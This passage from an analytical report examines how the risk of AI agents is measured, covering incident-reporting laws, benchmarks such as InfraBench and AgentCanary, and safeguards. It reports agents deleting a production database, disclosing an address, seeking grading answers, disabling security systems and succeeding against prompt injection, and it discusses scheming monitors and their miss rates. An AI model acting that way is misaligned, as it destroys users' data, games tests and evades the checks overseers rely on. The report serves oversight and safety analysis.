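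The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's list of reportable events, which the site reproduces, is much broader than the American lists. Companies that sign also agree to look for incidents in press reports, social media posts and incident databases, rather than only waiting for victims to contact them.

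| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | For companies that sign it |
| Who reports | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the largest models | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 2 days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
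| A deleted company database | No | No | Possibly, as serious harm to property |
| A disclosed home address | No, unless someone is hurt, and perhaps not then | No, unless someone is hurt, and perhaps not then | Possibly, as a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights |
| What the public learns | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | The reports go to authorities |

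PocketOS's deleted database wouldn't qualify in either state. Nobody was hurt, the agent didn't deceive Anthropic, and even a $500,000 loss would be far below the $1 billion threshold. The duty would also fall on Anthropic, as the model's developer, but PocketOS and Railway had the logs.

Under the EU Code, the deletion might count as serious harm to property if the case falls under EU law and a weekend without bookings is "serious" even when the data is recovered. The two-day deadline wouldn't apply, because a car rental system isn't critical infrastructure.

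It is less clear whether the disclosed address would count. Robb's case wouldn't in California or New York, since the buyer did no harm. If an agent gave an address to a violent former partner who then injured someone, the third category might apply, but only if misusing a permission counts as a "loss of control", which SB 53 doesn't define. The EU Code could cover the disclosure itself if it broke data protection law. But the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories and doesn't list Meta, which makes Muse.

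The attack on Hugging Face fits the EU Code much better, as a serious cybersecurity breach that must be reported within five days. It is harder to place under SB 53, because the damage was presumably far below $1 billion and OpenAI could argue that any deception took place inside a test. California could fairly reply that the test was designed to provoke hacking, not tampering with records.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission does not regard an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. It wants companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, because evidence is easily lost or overwritten. In California and New York, incident reports are exempt from public records laws, so the public may see an incident only as a number in a yearly summary, even if the developer reports it on time.

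### Risk reports and company filings

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require large developers to send officials a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The laws leave most of the content to the developer, so Delaney and colleagues wrote a guide with a single format that would suit both states and the EU. They want a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

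Each report examines the means, motive and opportunity of misbehaving models and of employees who misuse models. For a misbehaving model, evidence of means includes its scores on tests of programming and covert reasoning. Evidence of motive comes from "honeypot" tests, which tempt the model to misbehave, and from logs of misbehaviour that staff have observed. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on how closely people monitor it. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts would be evidence of motive, and the unmonitored 0.1% of traffic would be evidence of opportunity. The guide recommends keeping the part about employees confidential because it could help a malicious insider.

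The guide covers regular risk reports and leaves incident reporting to other standards. It also excludes honest mistakes, so if an AI developer's agent accidentally deleted an internal database, the guide's format would have no place for the deletion. The developer would almost certainly have no duty to report it in California or New York either.

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have a more general duty to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including those from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well this works for 1,901 incidents where the companies involved had filed documents before and after the incident. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk and checked whether each incident's type appeared in the filings.

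For half the incidents, the filings did not mention the risk type either before or after the incident. They covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, meaning cases in which an AI system malfunctioned or someone attacked it, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The study gives companies credit for general warnings, such as Meta's mention in January 2026 of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", so the 67% doesn't mean that companies disclosed two-thirds of their accidents. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Only 1% of the incidents led to a revised warning that referred to the specific event. The finding that many incidents have no matching warning is more robust, because 26% would still have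 no match if a warning about any kind of AI harm counted.

The pattern makes sense because an outage costs the company money, while a disclosed address costs it very little unless the victim sues. Investors are therefore more likely to read about the risks of infrastructure agents than those of personal agents. They will rarely read about either at small companies like PocketOS, which typically don't file with the SEC.

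### When a setting shows few incidents

The number of incidents on record is roughly

recorded incidents = H × n × a × t

H is the number of harms that occur, n is the share of them that somebody notices, a is the share of noticed harms that people trace to an agent, and t is the share of traced harms that someone makes public.

The public record can't show whether company agents or personal agents cause more harm, because nobody knows what share of harms people notice, trace to an agent and make public in each setting. As an example with invented shares, suppose each kind of agent causes 1,000 harms. In companies, people notice 90%, trace 80% of those to an agent and make 2% of the traced harms public, which gives about 14 recorded incidents. In private life the shares are 30%, 50% and 1%, which gives one or two. The record would then show roughly ten times as many incidents in companies,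 although both kinds of agent caused the same number of harms.

A low number of reported incidents is better evidence of safety for some kinds of harm than for others. If a large bank's payments stopped for a day, millions of people would notice, so a year without reports of such an outage is good evidence that agents didn't cause one. When an outage is reported with no mention of an agent, that is much weaker evidence that agents weren't involved, because the company decides what to publish about the cause. For leaks of private information, a lack of reports is hardly any evidence at all, since both the victim and the provider may be unaware of the leak.

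Whether harms come to light also depends on whether anyone looks for them. OpenAI found no scheming in the sessions it monitored, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of sessions and on the monitor's unknown miss rate. Anthropic learned of break-ins during tests only when it searched its old transcripts. Meta could similarly search its users' complaints about Muse and publish how many involved a disclosed address or an unwanted purchase.

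## How the risk is measured

If Meta announced that 40 complaints about Muse involved a disclosed address, nobody could tell from that number how risky the agent is. Forty disclosures in 10,000 conversations with buyers would be 0.4%, which is alarming for a mistake that can't be undone. Forty in 10 million would be 0.0004%. A rate needs two counts:

rate = number of harms ÷ number of occasions on which the harm could have happened

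Incident lists supply only the first count, and that count is incomplete. The second must come from usage data, tests or companies' operating records.

The choice of occasion also changes the result, and the same agent looks far safer when the risk is measured per tool call than per session. The clerk's request to the shop's agent took two tool calls, while a long coding task can take hundreds. If an agent destroys something once in every million tool calls and an average session has 200 calls, about one session in 5,000 is destructive.

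In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) test several agents working together in simulated company workflows. In one workflow, five service agents can each pay compensation to the same customer, so the total can exceed the company's cap even when every payment is within the limit of the agent that makes it. For each run, they record whether the failure could have happened, whether it did, whether its effects reached the final decision, and whether something stopped it first. They can therefore avoid counting runs in which nothing could have gone wrong as evidence of safety. They also capture failures that a safeguard caught, which the AI Incident Database usually leaves out.

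### What Anthropic's usage data covers

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) is probably the largest public study of what agents do rather than what they could do. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, and had Claude rate each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that nothing bad happens if the action goes wrong, and 10 means that substantial harm could result. A high autonomy score means that the agent seems to be working independently instead of following explicit instructions.

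Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Installing bug fixes on live web applications scored 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages scored 1.7 for risk but 7.5 for autonomy. The riskiest group among Anthropic's examples, attempts to build hidden ways to steal access keys, scored 6.0 for risk. Anthropic believes many calls of this sort came from security tests.

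The risk score measures what is at stake if an action fails, not how often actions fail. A group that scores 3.6 could have an error rate of one in ten or one in a million.

Three other results attracted more attention. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible; Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

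Claude inferred all this from single calls and the text around them. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper limit on the human involvement visible in that text. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, which Claude couldn't see. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of the financial trades in the sample may never have taken place.

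Irreversibility is especially hard to judge from a single call. For example, no one could have known from the deletion request at PocketOS that Railway kept separate backups.

The sample also leans heavily towards software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the calls, partly because the study sampled calls rather than jobs and a coding agent makes many calls per job. Most edits to a code file are easy to undo. A personal agent that mostly answers email would have a much higher share of irreversible actions, so the 0.8% figure does not apply to it.

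Anthropic can't reliably group calls to its public API into sessions, but it can for Claude Code, its own coding agent. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. The number of sessions would be a good denominator for a rate of file loss, but calculating that rate would also require a count of lost files.

### From 0.8% to a loss

At a rate of 0.8%, a million tool calls include 8,000 irreversible actions. Most are presumably what the user wanted, such as an email a customer was waiting for. To estimate the loss, we need to know how many were wrong and how widely the effects of each mistake spread.

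Suppose a shop's AI agent takes 8,000 actions and gets one in 500 wrong, making 16 mistakes. If all 16 are emails to the wrong customer, each costing $20 in apologies and vouchers, the loss is $320. If 15 are such emails and the other deletes the shop's order table, which has no backup, the loss is over $600,000. The error rate and the share of irreversible actions are the same in both cases.

At the same error rate, the other 992,000 actions include 1,984 mistakes, which are reversible only if somebody notices them in time. If 1% go unnoticed until the backups have expired or the return period has ended, that adds about 20 permanent losses, more than the 16 from actions that were irreversible to begin with.

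Anthropic's percentages also don't show how many of the 8,000 irreversible actions had a safeguard. Agents with no visible safeguard made 20% of all calls, so anywhere from zero to all 8,000 of the irreversible actions could have been unprotected. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, so oversight doesn't necessarily increase with the stakes, though people may well take more care when an action is irreversible.

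### Which tools developers install

Stein measured which tools are available to agents and which ones developers download. The study covers 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol by February 2026. An AI model sorted them by whether they read, analyse or change something. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

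Tools that act made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%. These shares measure installations, not actions, so a developer who installs a tool and never uses it counts as much as one whose agent calls it a thousand times a day. Developers usually download tools in packages, and Stein counted each download of a package as one use of every tool in it. Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages, and they leave out the ready-made connections that ordinary users turn on inside a chatbot. Stein warns that the download figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

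Most tool use (65%) can involve acting even though only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, because many actions can be undone. Saving a file, for example, counts as an action, but the user can usually restore the old version. The two figures also differ because installing a tool is not the same as calling it.

Stein also estimated the stakes, using a US government survey in which workers rated how much their decisions affect other people, money or their employer's reputation. Most of the tools that act support occupations with medium ratings, such as computer systems administration. But each tool is given the rating of the occupation it supports, so a tool that processes medical images is rated the same as medical work even if it can't prescribe anything.

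Counts of tools are most useful as an early warning. The number of packages with tools for making payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This growth shows that agents have more opportunities to pay the wrong person, though not that any agent has done so. Regulators could see the growth before any complaints arrived.

### Testing agents on broken servers

Researchers can calculate a failure rate from tests because they set the number of attempts and examine every one. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 repair and setup jobs, such as restoring power to a server, removing a crashed machine from a database cluster and recovering data from a damaged database. Each of 18 combinations of model and coding tool attempted every job three times. Every attempt began on a freshly built system, and the agent had full administrator rights, no human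 help and usually 30 minutes.

Average scores ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%. The best combination, Claude Fable 5 running in Claude Code, did everything right in 28 of its 36 attempts, or 77.8%. Its average score of 89.2% is higher because it includes partial credit, which helps compare agents but is less useful to a company that needs its database fully repaired.

Gao and colleagues also checked the state the agents left behind. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on the immediate repair, 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would survive a restart, and 38.9% of the checks on cleanup, such as removing leftover settings. The cleanup figure comes from only two of the jobs, and in one of them the agents almost never removed the marker for an open incident, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents clean up in general. The restart result is more worrying for anyone who relies on an outage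 alarm, because a repair that fails at the next restart looks sound until then.

Gao and colleagues then used an AI judge to search the logs of 515 attempts, containing 16,511 commands in total, for dangerous commands. They reported 27 flagged commands. In 22 of these, the agent was looking for the test's grading materials, and one agent downloaded the published solution twice. That is a problem for the test, but it wouldn't have damaged a company's servers. Of the other five commands, three destroyed files, including live copies of a database, and two switched off a security system across a group of machines to get around a single obstacle.

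Those five amount to one in about 3,300 commands, or, at most, one in about 100 attempts. Neither rate can be used to predict accidents at work, and Gao and colleagues say their counts are not "a calibrated risk rate". The logs were incomplete for several models, and the judge may have missed things. Every attempt also began with something broken or unfinished, whereas an agent at a company might mostly make routine edits. Agents probably do more damage in an emergency, but nobody knows how much of their normal work resembles one.

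One of the jobs shows how much a search for dangerous commands can miss. The agent had to recover data from a database whose latest changes were still in a separate log. Opening the database could trigger a cleanup of that log and discard the data. Gao and colleagues found this kind of destructive diagnosis in 13 of the 18 combinations, but the judge flagged destroyed files in only two. The command to open a database looks harmless, so the damage shows up in the system's final state rather than in the command's wording.

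### Testing agents under attack

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for security. Each of its 496 tasks runs in a sealed environment with working files, email, calendars and virtual bank accounts. The danger comes from one of five sources: a malicious user, instructions hidden in outside content, a tampered add-on, a corrupted memory, or the agent's own poor judgement. The 55 tasks in the last group involve no attacker. For example, a user might make a vague request that involves deleting something, and the safe response is to check or ask first.

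Li and colleagues score whether the harm happened, whether the agent recognised the danger and whether it still did the legitimate part of the job. They omit the last two scores where they don't apply. Separate scores are better than a single pass or fail because an agent can avoid harm by luck. When instructions were hidden in outside content, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for safe outcomes but below 25 for recognising the attack. The model may have avoided harm because it happened to ignore the hidden text, and a slightly different attack might work.

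Across 12 models, the share of unsafe outcomes ranged from 12.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.7% for GLM-4.7-Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged all the runs, including its own. Li and colleagues chose it as the judge because its judgements were the most stable and the closest to people's in a small pilot. Its lead over the second-placed model is large enough that bias towards its own runs probably doesn't explain all of it, but a second judge would have been a useful check.

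The percentages depend heavily on the mix of attacks the researchers included. On average, the models had unsafe outcomes in 9% of the tasks with hidden instructions in outside content and 62% of those with tampered add-ons. A test with equal numbers of each would give 35.5%. If 99 out of 100 attacks came through outside content and one through an add-on, the same models would fail in about 9.5%. The overall figures give all five sources equal weight, which is a reasonable way to compare models, but the five don't occur equally often in real use.

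Attack strength also affects the results, but stronger attacks don't always cause more unsafe outcomes. When an attacking program could revise its requests after each failure, GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 22% to 39%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 33% to 20%, perhaps because the more elaborate requests looked more suspicious.

### Failed changes and time to restore service

Software teams were measuring how often changes break things long before they had agents. The best-known definitions come from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) defines the change failure rate (or "change fail rate") as the share of deployments, meaning installations of a new version on the live system, that require immediate intervention, usually undoing the change or rushing out a fix.

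Time to restore service is how long the team takes to recover. DORA now calls it "failed deployment recovery time" and counts only recovery from a failed deployment. DORA also tracks a rework rate, the share of deployments that were unplanned and caused by a production incident. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), DORA added this rate in 2024 because the change failure rate didn't fit statistically with its other measures.

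If the online shop makes 200 deployments in a month and ten need an immediate fix, its change failure rate is 5%. If each fix takes 40 minutes, customers have had 400 minutes of trouble. These figures come from ordinary work and can be compared with the total number of deployments. Neither incident lists nor tests provide both.

These metrics still miss most of the agent accidents that made headlines. The agent at PocketOS didn't deploy anything, so the company's change failure rate could have been zero in the month it lost its database. Errors that don't prompt immediate intervention, such as Sydney parcels labelled for Austria, don't count either. The rate also gives a misplaced button the same weight as a wiped table, unless the team adds a severity grade like the five-point scale that Al Hasan and Biswas applied to complaints. A service can also be restored long before its data, as PocketOS's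 customers found.

### Has AI made changes fail more often?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI has made software delivery less stable, but it is weak evidence of how much. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 and found that greater AI use was associated with faster software delivery but also with more instability, which DORA measures by combining failed changes and rework. Google Cloud (2025) attributes this to AI speeding up the writing of code, which exposes weak testing and slow feedback later in the process.

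DORA reports these effects in standard deviations, so they can't be converted into a number of failures. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the numbers are relative. The survey covers all kinds of AI assistance, from a suggested line of code to an agent with write access, and relies on what respondents say about their own teams. Teams under pressure may both adopt AI faster and break more things.

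DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) tells companies to expect temporary instability after adopting AI and to monitor their change failure rate during it. A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), reports that the rate in DORA's planning model rises from 5% to 6%, or one additional failure per 100 deployments. But DORA says that companies need to adjust the assumptions in its calculator to fit their own circumstances.

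Vendors that collect data directly from engineering systems report much larger changes. Faros, which has data on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, found that production incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) rose 242.7%. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that bugs per developer rose 54% in the company's 2026 findings, compared with 9% in 2025.

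An increase of 242.7% makes the ratio about 3.4 times what it was, but that could be a rise from 1 incident per 1,000 pull requests to 3.4, or from 50 to 171. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The blog post gives the same 242% and reports that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%, while Faros reports that merged pull requests per developer rose 16.2%. If incidents rose by 60% and pull requests by 16%, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 38%. The 242.7% may be an average over teams, which a few small teams with many incidents could raise sharply. Until someone explains the gap, it would be a mistake to read the 242.7% as meaning that changes have become 3.4 times as dangerous.

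Better comparisons are also getting harder to make. In *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), which covers more than 500 companies, DX, another vendor, reports that AI wrote 52.7% of code in the second quarter of 2026, up from 24% at the end of 2025. DX's researchers discuss emerging concerns about failure rates in a podcast on the same data, *AI in engineering* (2026). But DX (2026) had already concluded in its previous report that comparing AI users with non-users no longer works, because 93% of the industry uses AI.

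A company can still compare changes made by agents with changes made by people, as long as it accounts for difficulty. Suppose agents fail in 3% of easy changes and 15% of hard ones, while engineers fail in 2% and 10%. If 90% of the agents' changes are easy, their overall failure rate is 4.2%. If only 30% of the engineers' changes are easy, theirs is 7.6%. The agents look much safer overall, even though they fail more often on both easy and hard changes.

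Personal agents don't seem to have any standard measure like this. A provider could compare the return rate for an agent's purchases with the rate for things users bought themselves. That would catch mistakes like buying the wrong printer ink, but not a disclosed address or a misleading message to a friend, because neither leaves a record that anyone could count as a failure.

### What a clean record proves

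Many companies will have no severe event to count, which is good news but doesn't mean that the rate is zero. Suppose an agent has completed n sessions without a severe event. If the true chance per session is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, we set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

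n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence, because if the true rate were higher, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

After 600 sessions without a severe event, the upper bound on the rate of such events is 0.5%. That is still high, because a firm running 600 sessions a month at that rate would average three severe events a month. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 sessions without a severe event.

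All this assumes that somebody would have noticed a severe event. If a monitor catches only a share d of them, the chance of a detected event in each session is p × d, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd)

With 600 sessions, the bound is 0.5% if the monitor catches every case and 0.83% if it catches 60%. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents found no scheming in tens of millions of sessions. If there were 20 million sessions and the monitor caught every case, the bound on scheming would be one in 6.7 million. If it caught only 1%, the bound would be one in 67,000. Without a reliable figure for d, the share of cases the monitor catches, the large number of sessions is weaker evidence of a low rate than it appears.

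The formula also shows why it's hard to compare the two settings. Suppose a company has run 10,000 sessions of an infrastructure agent with no known severe event, and would notice 90% of such events because they take the service down. Its bound is one in 3,000. The provider of a personal agent has run 10 million sessions with no known harmful disclosure, but would learn of only one in 1,000 such disclosures. Its bound is about one in 3,300, nearly the same as the company's despite a thousand times as many sessions.

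A company can estimate d, the share of failures its monitor catches, by planting known failures and counting how many the monitor detects. The estimate will probably be too high, because planted failures resemble those the monitor's designers already had in mind.

The sessions must also resemble the ones that the company wants to predict. Summer Yue had weeks of clean sessions with OpenClaw on a small test inbox, but none on an inbox large enough to trigger compaction. When a vendor replaces the model, at least some of the evidence from earlier sessions no longer applies. Claude Fable 5 made 36 InfraBench attempts with no reported flags, which would give an upper bound of about 8% even with a perfect judge. These attempts were three tries at each of 12 jobs, so they provide less information than 36 different jobs would.

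### When the average hides the loss

Two agents could have the same average loss of five cents per session. The first loses $5 in one session out of 100, perhaps by choosing a slow delivery that the user then has to upgrade. The second loses $500,000 in one session out of 10 million.

A sample of 10,000 sessions from each agent will include about 100 losses from the first, enough to estimate its average loss quite accurately. For the second, there is a 99.9% chance that the sample will contain no losses, which makes the estimate zero. Even with a million sessions, there is a 90% chance of finding none. If the disaster does occur in that million, the estimate will be at least 50 cents per session, ten times the true average. The measured average for an agent whose losses are mostly rare and large is therefore nearly always too low and occasionally far too high.

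Averaging risk scores can also hide rare, high-risk actions. If 999 tool calls have a risk score of 1 and one has a score of 10, the average is 1.009. Anthropic acknowledges that its averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier", and its privacy rules remove groups of actions that only a few customers perform, which may include some of the most unusual ones. Medians can hide changes in the longest periods of uninterrupted work in Claude Code. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

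It's better to report severe events separately, even when none have occurred, with the number of sessions and the upper bound on the event rate. Companies can also estimate the worst loss in advance from what the agent's credentials allow and whether the backups are separate. For a rare disaster, this estimate is usually more informative than the track record because the loss formula depends only on the reach of one action and the share of damage that is unrecoverable.

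### Why attacks and outages don't share a scale

Attack success rates for consumer agents and change failure rates for infrastructure agents measure different things, so a 50% attack success rate and a 5% change failure rate do not show that consumer agents are ten times as risky.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | Calls that appear impossible to undo | Calls through Anthropic's public API | 0.8% |
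| Use of tools that act | Downloads of tools that change something | Downloads of agent tools | 65% in February 2026 |
| Dangerous commands | Commands that a judge flagged | Commands in a test on broken or unfinished systems | 27 of 16,511 |
| Attack success | Attacks that caused harm | Attacks that testers chose to make | 12.9% to 61.7%, depending on the model |
| Change failure rate | Deployments that needed an immediate fix | All deployments | 5% rising to 6% in a planning model |

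An attack success rate measures how often an agent causes harm when it is attacked. Multiplying it by the chance that a session contains an attack gives the rate of harm in ordinary use. If attacks succeed half the time and one session in 100,000 contains one, the agent causes harm in one session in 200,000. If one session in 100 contains an attack, the same laboratory result means harm in one session in 200, which is 1,000 times the risk to the user.

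A change failure rate already reflects how often problems occur, because it counts everything the team deployed. But it is measured per deployment, so it can't be applied to a private user, who deploys nothing. The harms also differ, since a failed change may take a website down for 40 minutes, while a successful attack may expose the user's medical emails to a stranger.

In principle, expected loss per year could serve as a common scale. For accidents, it is the number of changes multiplied by the failure rate and the average loss per failure. For attacks, it is the number of attacks that reach the agent multiplied by the success rate and the average loss per success. Companies can measure the number of changes and their failure rate. For attacks, testers have measured only the success rate, and the losses often involve privacy or safety, which are hard to price.

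Even a perfect count of last year's attacks might poorly predict next year's, because criminals repeat attacks that make money. Accidents, such as an agent misreading a folder name, don't become more common because they did a lot of damage. If attacks on an agent often succeed but have been rare so far, criminals may not have targeted it yet. Providers could at least supply the missing count of attempted attacks by scanning the emails and web pages their agents read and reporting how many per million contain hidden instructions.

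## What each safeguard prevents

The damage from a mistake depends as much on the safeguards around an agent as on the model. With an undo period, the online shop could lose its whole order table and recover it within minutes.

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) divide technical controls into those that make a failure less likely and those that limit its scope or severity. They expect significant risk to remain even after an organisation adopts several controls. This is plausible because each common safeguard leaves a different gap.

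| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves | Where it is practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | Damage beyond what the task needs | Mistakes within the permission | Companies; at home only if the service offers narrow permissions |
| Approval by a person | Actions the person recognises as wrong | Actions the person approves from habit or can't interpret | Rare, important actions in either setting |
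| Command filter | Commands on a list of known dangers | Damage from commands that look harmless | Coding agents, as an extra layer |
| Sandbox | Changes outside a sealed area | Damage inside it and in connected accounts | Coding and testing |
| Held-back changes | Unwanted edits, until someone accepts them | Leaks and messages already sent | Files, code and settings |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss, if someone notices in time | Overwritten data and late discoveries | Cloud services and mailboxes |
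| Separate backup | Permanent loss of whatever it holds | The outage, recent changes and leaks | Both settings, if someone sets it up |

### Narrow credentials

A narrow credential protects a system no matter how the model interprets its task, because the system itself refuses forbidden requests. Abdelwahab explains that Railway offers tokens at three levels. An account token covers everything its owner can reach, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be confined to one environment, such as staging. The agent at PocketOS found an account token. A token confined to staging would presumably have failed when the agent used it on the production volume.

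These levels mainly restrict where a token works, so an agent with a staging token might still delete everything in staging. A credential that also restricts the action doesn't prevent every mistake. If the shop's agent may change only the country column, it can't delete an order, but it can still send the Sydney parcels to Austria by entering the wrong country.

Narrow credentials also take effort. Abdelwahab admits that the right kind of token existed but that Railway's setup made it easy to create one with more access than the work required.

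### Why approval weakens with repetition

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading the prompts, since an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

In a test that Anthropic ran, 1,053 testers each received a request to approve a dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) blocked it, according to a summary by the website Hyrax. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

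Users approve requests without reading them partly because reading rarely reveals a problem. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, a user has to read for over five hours to catch one. Each harmless request also strengthens the habit of approving.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that more prompts can lead to a worse result. Anthropic's figures show how. Suppose one harness asks about every action, and after well over fifty prompts its user blocks 5% of the dangerous ones. Another harness asks so rarely that its user still blocks 17% of the dangerous actions it asks about, but it fails to ask about 30% of them. The second user stops about 12% of all dangerous actions, more than twice as many as the first, though both users let most of them through.

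Something similar seems to happen when people review code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The changes weren't getting smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. Some reviewers may have correctly learned that a particular agent was reliable, but the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely.

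Reviewing an agent's code doesn't replace approving its actions, because the effects of an action may never appear in the code, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out. An agent can write a correct function and delete a database while writing it. The study also cites usage data showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but interrupt the agent more often as well. Interrupting helps with a long, visible mistake, but not with a deletion that takes nine seconds.

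Fewer and better approval prompts would help. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they evidently read plans more carefully than single commands, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. Users could then approve file edits quickly and check the rare irreversible action more carefully.

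Human approval may work better for some consumer actions than for coding. A person buys things through Muse far less often than a developer's agent runs commands, and almost anyone can judge a product and its price. In a company, approval makes the most sense for a few drastic actions on production systems, provided the system enforces it. AWS had a sign-off rule, but apparently it wasn't enforced this way for Kiro.

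### What a filter can learn from a command

A command filter checks the text of each command against a list of rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Three of the six harnesses Zhong and colleagues compared come with roughly 120 rules or more.

However long the list is, the text of a command doesn't determine its effect. The effect also depends on the contents of the program it runs, the files that program finds and the machine's settings at that moment. A command to run the tests may be harmless in one project and empty a database in another where the cleanup step is written differently. The developer who lost 48,218 files in September 2026 had an agent delete a test copy that contained links to the real folders. A similar command would have been safe without those links.

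A list of forbidden commands is never complete, because different programs can have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues found this failure to account for effects in 52 of their 290 reports. Filters are easy to add and can catch a few notorious commands, but they are unsafe as the only protection.

Cursor, whose code editor PocketOS was using, has since added an automated reviewer. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes it as a small AI model that checks an action before it runs. The model compares the action with the user's request and can open project files, so it can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. If it blocks the action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent often finds a safer way without involving the user.

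To test the reviewer, Cursor's staff labelled 6,122 actions from about 12 hours of the company's development work and added invented cases in which an agent reads secrets or touches production data. They also ran the cases repeatedly, because a reviewer that allows an action in six runs and blocks it in four probably has unclear rules.

In use, the reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions the reviewer lets through, so these figures show that it is convenient but not how safe it is.

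Anthropic has published a miss rate for its own version, auto mode. In the test with 1,053 people, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%) and did equally well late in a session. Resilient Cyber reports that an earlier evaluation found auto mode missed 17% of real cases of overeager agent behavior and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic warned at the time that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. That warning and the later result can both be right, because most people in the later test weren't reviewing carefully.

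Automated reviewers can also lack the information they need. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a risky action may get through if the user's intent is ambiguous or the model doesn't have enough context about the environment. At PocketOS, a reviewer might have stopped the deletion because nobody had asked for it. But if the reviewer had wrongly assumed, as the agent did, that the volume belonged to staging, it might have allowed the deletion.

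### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files and network connections a command can reach, whatever the command is. If the sandbox contains only one project folder, an agent inside it can't wipe the home directory by mistake.

A sandboxed agent can still wipe the project, and it can leak any password stored inside the sandbox. A sandbox can also block legitimate work, such as tests and builds that need files elsewhere. Many harnesses then offer to run the command again without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users tend to turn the sandbox off. Zhong and colleagues found a poorly fitting sandbox in 41 reports. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

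That maintenance is reasonable for a company that runs the same kind of job every day, but harder for a private user. A sandbox also does little for an agent whose job is to answer email. OpenAI's dots have their own computer, which protects the user's laptop from a bad command, but a dot connected to a mailbox can still send the wrong message.

### Holding changes back

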